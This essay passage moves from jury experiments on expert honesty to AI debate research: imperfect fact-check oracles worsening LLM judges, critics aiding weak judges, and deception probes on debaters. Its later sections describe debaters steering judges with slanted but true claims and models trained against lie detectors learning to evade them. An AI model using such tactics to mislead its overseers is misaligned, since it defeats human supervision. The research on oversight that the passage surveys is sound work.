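### When a possible check misleads

The 50% check should have helped the jurors even if no expert had become more honest, because it guaranteed two true statements on about half the problems. A juror who answered only when the experts agreed would have earned about 25 cents a problem on average. The actual jurors earned less than one cent more than the control group.

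When both statements were true, jurors with a 50% chance of a check did about as well as jurors in the competition treatment. On the other problems, they earned about 25 cents less than jurors who heard such statements with no chance of a check. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2009) divides the same data by the difficulty of the problem. On problems that most of the control group failed to solve, the control group earned 2 cents on average, while jurors with a 50% chance of a check lost 9 cents and would have done better to leave every answer blank.

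A plausible explanation is that the possibility of a check made jurors trust statements that nobody had checked. The experimenter always checked both experts or neither, so a disagreement proved that no check had taken place. Jurors who didn't work this out may have picked one answer with too much confidence. A visible flag showing whether a check had taken place would have prevented this mistake. Unlucky die rolls could also account for some of the loss.

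### Which jurors gained, and on which problems

Competition alone raised jurors' earnings on hard problems from 2 cents to 13, but not on easy ones, where they went from 29 cents to 25. It also didn't narrow the gap between jurors with high and low SAT scores, who earned 19 and 7 cents. With the $15 penalty, the two groups earned almost the same (36 and 35 cents). Deterrents on the experts therefore helped most where jurors were least able to judge for themselves.

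Boudreau and McCubbins also ran treatments with no penalties or checks in which the experts could argue. Each expert could give up to three reasons for an answer and reply to the other's reasons. The hostile expert lied every time, so jurors always heard a disagreement, yet their chance of a correct answer rose by 43 or 44 percentage points. That is close to the gain from the 50% check with a $1 charge.

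Arguing helped jurors only on easy problems, where they earned 45 cents when experts could argue for free, compared with 25 cents with bare statements. On hard problems they earned 12 cents with arguing and 13 cents with bare statements. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most jurors could not follow the reasons on the hard problems, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying. A penalty, unlike an argument, helps even jurors who can't tell a good reason from a bad one, and the $1 penalty raised earnings on hard problems to 36 cents.

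### One expert or two?

Every treatment with experts in the 2008 and 2009 papers had two, so those papers cannot show whether verification has a larger effect with two experts than with one. The dissertation also tested a single hostile expert, with similar problems, the same pay for jurors and some of the same deterrents. The next table compares the two sets of results, as how many more cents jurors earned per problem than the control group.

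| Deterrent | One hostile expert | One hostile and one helpful expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 6 |
| $1 penalty | 4 | 23 |
| $5 penalty | −3 | 25 |
| $15 penalty | 26 | 29 |
| Half checked, $2 if caught | 10 | 13 |
| All checked, $2 if caught | 26 | 34 |

In theory, jurors should learn nothing from a lone hostile expert who faces no deterrent. Assuming they did learn nothing, the 50% check added 10 cents with one expert and 7 with two, and the full check added 26 and 28. Verification then added about as much with one expert as with two, but the data are too thin to show whether it substitutes for rivalry or complements it.

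Small penalties seem to work better when experts compete. The $5 penalty did nothing for jurors who heard one expert but added 19 cents for those who heard two. The payoffs in the small game may explain why. A lone expert whom the jurors believe gains $11 by lying instead of telling the truth, so a $5 penalty isn't enough to make the expert credible. When another expert contradicts the lie, the liar can gain only about $4. The $15 penalty was large enough in either case, so the second expert made little difference.

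This comparison is rough because the figures for one expert are simple averages, while those for two come from a regression that adjusts for the difficulty of the problems and the students' backgrounds. The jurors also knew that the lone expert was hostile, so adding a second expert meant adding one who wanted them to be right. A direct test would have used the same jurors and problems with and without the helpful expert, and with and without each deterrent.

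In the experiments with one expert, jurors earned 8 cents with a 30% chance of a check, 17 cents with a $1 penalty, and 26 cents with both. Adding the $1 penalty to a 90% chance of a check, or a 30% chance of a check to the $15 penalty, made no significant difference. Boudreau attributes this to jurors using only as many cues as they need. An equally good explanation is that two weak deterrents together may be enough to keep the expert honest, while a strong one is enough by itself.

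### How far this carries to a courtroom

No direct replication of the two papers appears to exist. Their jurors decided alone, earned money for being right, and had just passed a quiz on the experts' incentives. Real jurors may know that perjury is a crime but have no idea how often courts detect or punish it.

Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, tested whether the oath makes claims more believable outside the laboratory. In a large number of experiments, including several national surveys, telling people that someone had made a statement in court or before Congress rarely changed what they believed. This is compatible with the finding that penalties make experts more honest, but it suggests that listeners may not find sworn speakers more credible, in which case part of the benefit seen in the laboratory would be lost.

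Mock-jury research with more realistic trials is also less encouraging about competition between experts. When mock jurors read a trial transcript, an opposing expert made them more sceptical of all the experts but no more alert to flaws in the other expert's testimony. An experiment that uses a maths problem may overstate the benefits of competition, because some jurors can work out the answer and see which expert is lying.

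Margaret Kovera's research page, *Expert Evidence*, describes three studies of concurrent testimony. In this procedure, the judge tells the jury what the experts agree on, and the experts then testify together about the rest and question each other. Jurors would hear from the judge where the experts agree, which Boudreau and McCubbins's students had to infer from matching answers.

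## Language models in debate before a judge with a few fact-checks

Some of Boudreau and McCubbins's jurors did worse when a check was possible, probably because they trusted statements that nobody had checked. Language models acting as judges have also done worse with a fact-checker than without one, even though the checks really took place. This evidence comes from research on AI debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

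Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a model trained to win would learn to be honest. OpenAI illustrated the idea with a debate about where to go on holiday. One model recommends Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only a small question about passports.

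Irving and colleagues supported this hope with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time who sees one answer and its justification can settle only questions in the class NP, whose answers have short proofs. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which is probably a far larger class. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) find that the number of bits of the debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

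These results are consistent with the proof that a judge gains nothing from opposed debaters who can send any message without penalty, because the judge in debate theory can check the final point and never gets that check wrong. The rival narrows the dispute to something small enough to check, and the check gives the judge a reason to listen to the rival. The theory therefore assumes that rivalry and detection make each other more useful, at least when the debaters and the check are perfect.

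### A judge with a few questions

Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal, describes a 2026 experiment in which the checks were few and imperfect. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read the description and debated for three rounds, each defending the answer the experimenter had assigned to it.

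The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it never saw the description. It could ask an oracle a few questions. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each question had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The experimenter ran three debates on each question, 318 in all, and had both judges rule on them with zero, one, two and five questions allowed. The table shows how often the side with the wrong answer won.

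| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The 70B judge picked the wrong side in 6 of 318 debates without questions, 28 with one question and 30 with two. Chance is very unlikely to explain a rise that large, even though the three debates on each question are not independent. The 8B judge's errors rose from 59 debates to 68, 83 and 73, but only the rise to 83 is hard to explain by chance.

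The row for 20 questions covers only 39 debates. A judge with an error rate of 1.9% would judge all 39 correctly almost half the time, so the experiment can't show that 20 questions are better than none. The 8B judge has no result for 20 questions because the questions and answers were too long for the model to read at once.

Both judges ruled on the same transcripts regardless of the number of questions, so the checks can't have changed what the debaters said. A judge who weighed every answer correctly would not have done worse on average with the oracle, since ignoring it was always an option. The extra errors must come from how the judges used the answers.

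### False alarms and irrelevant truths

The experimenter read the debates in which a judge ruled correctly without questions but wrongly with them. For the 70B judge, the oracle had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest side in about 60% of these cases. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The oracle answered "no", but it should have answered "not addressed" because the text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute.

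When there are only two answers and each has a defender, any trust the honest side loses because a fact-check wrongly flags it goes to the liar.

About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors came from asking the oracle about statements by the dishonest side that were true but had little to do with the question. The oracle confirmed these statements, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case.

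A published sample debate suggests why such statements were easy to find. The question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one trading power against its rival. The right answer was that it had strengthened that power by forcing it to learn to smelt iron. The debater with the wrong answer accepted that iron output had overtaken bronze but called this misleading because the new technology had been so costly to develop. This argument is slanted but contains no false statement for an oracle to catch.

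Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters who make only correct claims still have some room to steer the judge, because they can choose which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their study, a debater could use these choices to influence what the judge learned about other matters without making the verdict wrong. The 8B judge's mistakes suggest that such choices can also lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

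### How much a flag should count

The two debaters defend opposite answers, so exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose the judge asks about a statement by one side and the oracle answers "no". If that side is wrong, this happens at the detection rate, and if it is right, at the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the flagged side is wrong become

odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

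The weight of a flag is the rate at which the oracle flags the wrong side's statements divided by the rate at which it flags the right side's. If the oracle flags 80% of the wrong side's statements and 5% of the right side's, each flag has a weight of 16. If false alarms rose to 20%, the weight would drop to 4, although the oracle would catch as many lies as before.

Whether a weight of 16 is enough depends on how accurate the judge already is. Without questions, the 70B judge was right in 312 debates and wrong in 6, odds of 52 to 1. On average, a flag against the side this judge favours should change the ruling only if its weight is above 52, which at an 80% detection rate requires a false-alarm rate of about 1.5% or less. The 8B judge was right in 259 debates and wrong in 59, so a weight of 4.4 would be enough.

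An oracle that helps a weak judge can hurt a strong one that relies on it too much. If the 70B judge used the oracle with a weight of 16 to check one statement by the side it favours, and switched sides whenever the oracle returned "no", it would correct about 5 of its 6 errors. But it would also switch away from about 16 of the 312 honest debaters it had rightly favoured, and so end with about 17 wrong rulings, nearly three times as many as before. An 8B judge following the same rule would go from 59 errors to about 25.

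A "yes" also has a weight, which is the share of the right side's statements that the oracle confirms divided by the share of the wrong side's. If only a quarter of the wrong side's statements are literally false, even an oracle that catches every falsehood confirms the other 75%. With 5% false alarms, it confirms 95% of the right side's. A "yes" then has a weight of 1.27, which moves a judge from even odds to 56%. The 8B judge seems to have treated confirmations as far stronger evidence than that.

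The same arithmetic gives a plausible reason for accuracy to fall with a few questions and recover with many, a pattern the Manifund proposal calls U-shaped. At the rates in the last example, with one question to each side, finding one side flagged and the other cleared has a weight of about 6. With ten questions to each side, finding more flags on one side has a weight of about 20, because a single false alarm no longer decides the result. These figures assume that the oracle's mistakes are independent. If it consistently misreads the same passage, further questions help less.

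### What the experiment leaves open

The models were old and small by the standards of late 2026, and the 70B judge was no weaker than the debaters. The experimenter told one model to defend the wrong answer, so the results don't show how often a model would choose to. Nobody trained the debaters against the judge, and the dishonest one had no strategy beyond arguing as convincingly as it could. A debater trained to win might learn to bring up irrelevant truths deliberately, or to lure its opponent into loosely worded claims that the fact-checks would wrongly flag as false.

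Also, no judge in the experiment saw the two answers without a debate, so some of the 98% accuracy may come from the right answers looking more plausible. The experiment didn't test a lone debater with and without the oracle either, so it can't show whether checks add less when there is a rival, as they did for Rentschler and Samad's students. It does show that a rival can leave a judge so accurate that an imperfect check has almost nothing left to correct.

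The applicants on Manifund propose to repeat the experiment with a better oracle, larger models and dishonest debaters that pick the best of several arguments. They accept that both failures may be artefacts of the original design. The oracle's errors look the easiest to reduce, since the false alarm about the Directorate came from an answer that didn't follow the oracle's instructions.

### The critic's first speech

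Other experiments test what a second speaker adds without an oracle. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief. The share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single consultant arguing for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no real change.

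A rival therefore helped human judges where a lone advocate did not, though 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the value of a rival's first speech separately from that of later speeches. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then defended its solution. In some runs a second copy of that model, the critic, read the solution, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and ruled on whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree with the proposer, it was more like an inspector than like the opposed advocates in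 earlier sections.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The table shows the gain from adding a critic and how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct rulings.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
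|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objection for itself. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after reading the criticism, summarising it as if it were testimony.

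It is hard to tell which of these conditions matters most, because there were only five pairings and the more capable models were on the successful side. The gain in the first pairing also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives two worked examples of the difference a critic can make. In one, a program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have subtree sizes adding up to a given sum. It ruled out only sums below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases, which the program passed, and accepted it. When a critic supplied the correct minimum and a failing case (three nodes and a sum of 3, where the minimum is 5), the judge traced the case and rejected the program.

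In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, though the code had no such rule, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

The judge benefited from one independent objection that was specific enough to test, and later speeches added almost nothing. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the solution and the critic's opening, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. A second consultant defending the solution did not match the critic in the two code pairings where they tried it.

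Rebuttals may matter more while models are still learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. The critic easily swayed a weaker judge, but letting the first model reply brought accuracy nearly back to what the stronger judge achieved without a reply. The weaker judge still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the stronger one.

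The judge in the oracle experiment chose its own questions, and the 8B judge often chose badly. A critic points the judge to the claim that matters. An untested remedy is to let each debater choose which of its opponent's statements the oracle checks. The honest side would pick a false statement, and the dishonest side could gain only if the oracle wrongly flagged a true one.

### Reading the debaters' internal states

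An oracle compares a statement with a text, while a lie detector for a language model can examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes words, for signs that the model is arguing for something false. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a debate judge such a detector for one or both debaters. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a related idea, combining activation monitoring with interrogation, among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

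The detector closest to what a debate would need comes from *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the two kinds of argument apart using the models' activations. Accuracy was no better than chance for the smallest models (1.5 billion parameters), 70% to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason step by step. The experiments had only one speaker and no judge.

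Suppose a probe flags 90% of debaters defending a wrong answer and 10% of those defending a right one. A flag then has a weight of 9. If the probe reads only one debater, a flag is enough to outweigh the verdict of the 8B judge from the oracle experiment, and following the probe would cut that judge's errors from 18.6% to 10%. The 70B judge should ignore it. If the probe reads both debaters and flags only one, the two readings together have a weight of 81, enough to outweigh either judge's verdict. Reading both debaters would cut errors to about 4% for the 8B judge and from 1.9% to 1.3% for the 70B judge.

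These figures assume that the probe's errors on the two debaters are unrelated to each other and to the judge's errors, which is optimistic when both debaters are copies of one model. Still, they suggest that probing only one debater wastes much of the information a debate offers, because a flag on one debater becomes convincing when the probe finds nothing on the other.

Two other studies each ran part of the missing experiment. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) gave a monitoring model a deception probe's readings on a single assistant, and found only a modest improvement over a monitor that saw the text alone. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) took readings from both sides of a debate about essay marks but did not pass them to the judge. The readings were the probabilities the model gave to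 each word it wrote, and the study looked for serious reasoning failures, such as invented evidence, instead of lies.

The signal worked much better on the model that built the case than on the model that criticised it. Given a flawed argument and a sound one picked at random, the signal ranked the flawed one as more suspect 80% of the time for the builder and 63% for the critic, where chance is 50%. So in this study, even a detector applied to both sides would have been partly one-sided. That may suit a judge who tends to accept whatever the builder says, because in the small game it seemed better to check the side the judge already leans towards. The results are preliminary and come from a single small model.

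Lie detectors that work well on models told to lie may not work as well on models that have learned to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors on open-weight models of up to a trillion parameters. When the models were instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold false positions, every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. The researchers conclude in a summary of the paper that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims that a model is lying.

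Training debaters against a lie detector could also change their behaviour, as an inspector changes what an advocate says. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes probes that catch 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, and examines the effect of using one in training. Models became honest if, among other conditions, the detector caught enough lies and the training kept them close to an honest original model. Otherwise they learned to evade the detector. In a debate, a rival could expose a lie that the probe missed, which might make evasion less rewarding, but nobody has tested this.

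A lie detector would also find little in debates like those of Elasky and colleagues. Their proposer wrote the best solution it could, so its wrong solutions were usually mistakes, which a probe for deception would not be expected to flag. A critic who finds a case where the solution fails exposes the error whether or not it was deliberate.
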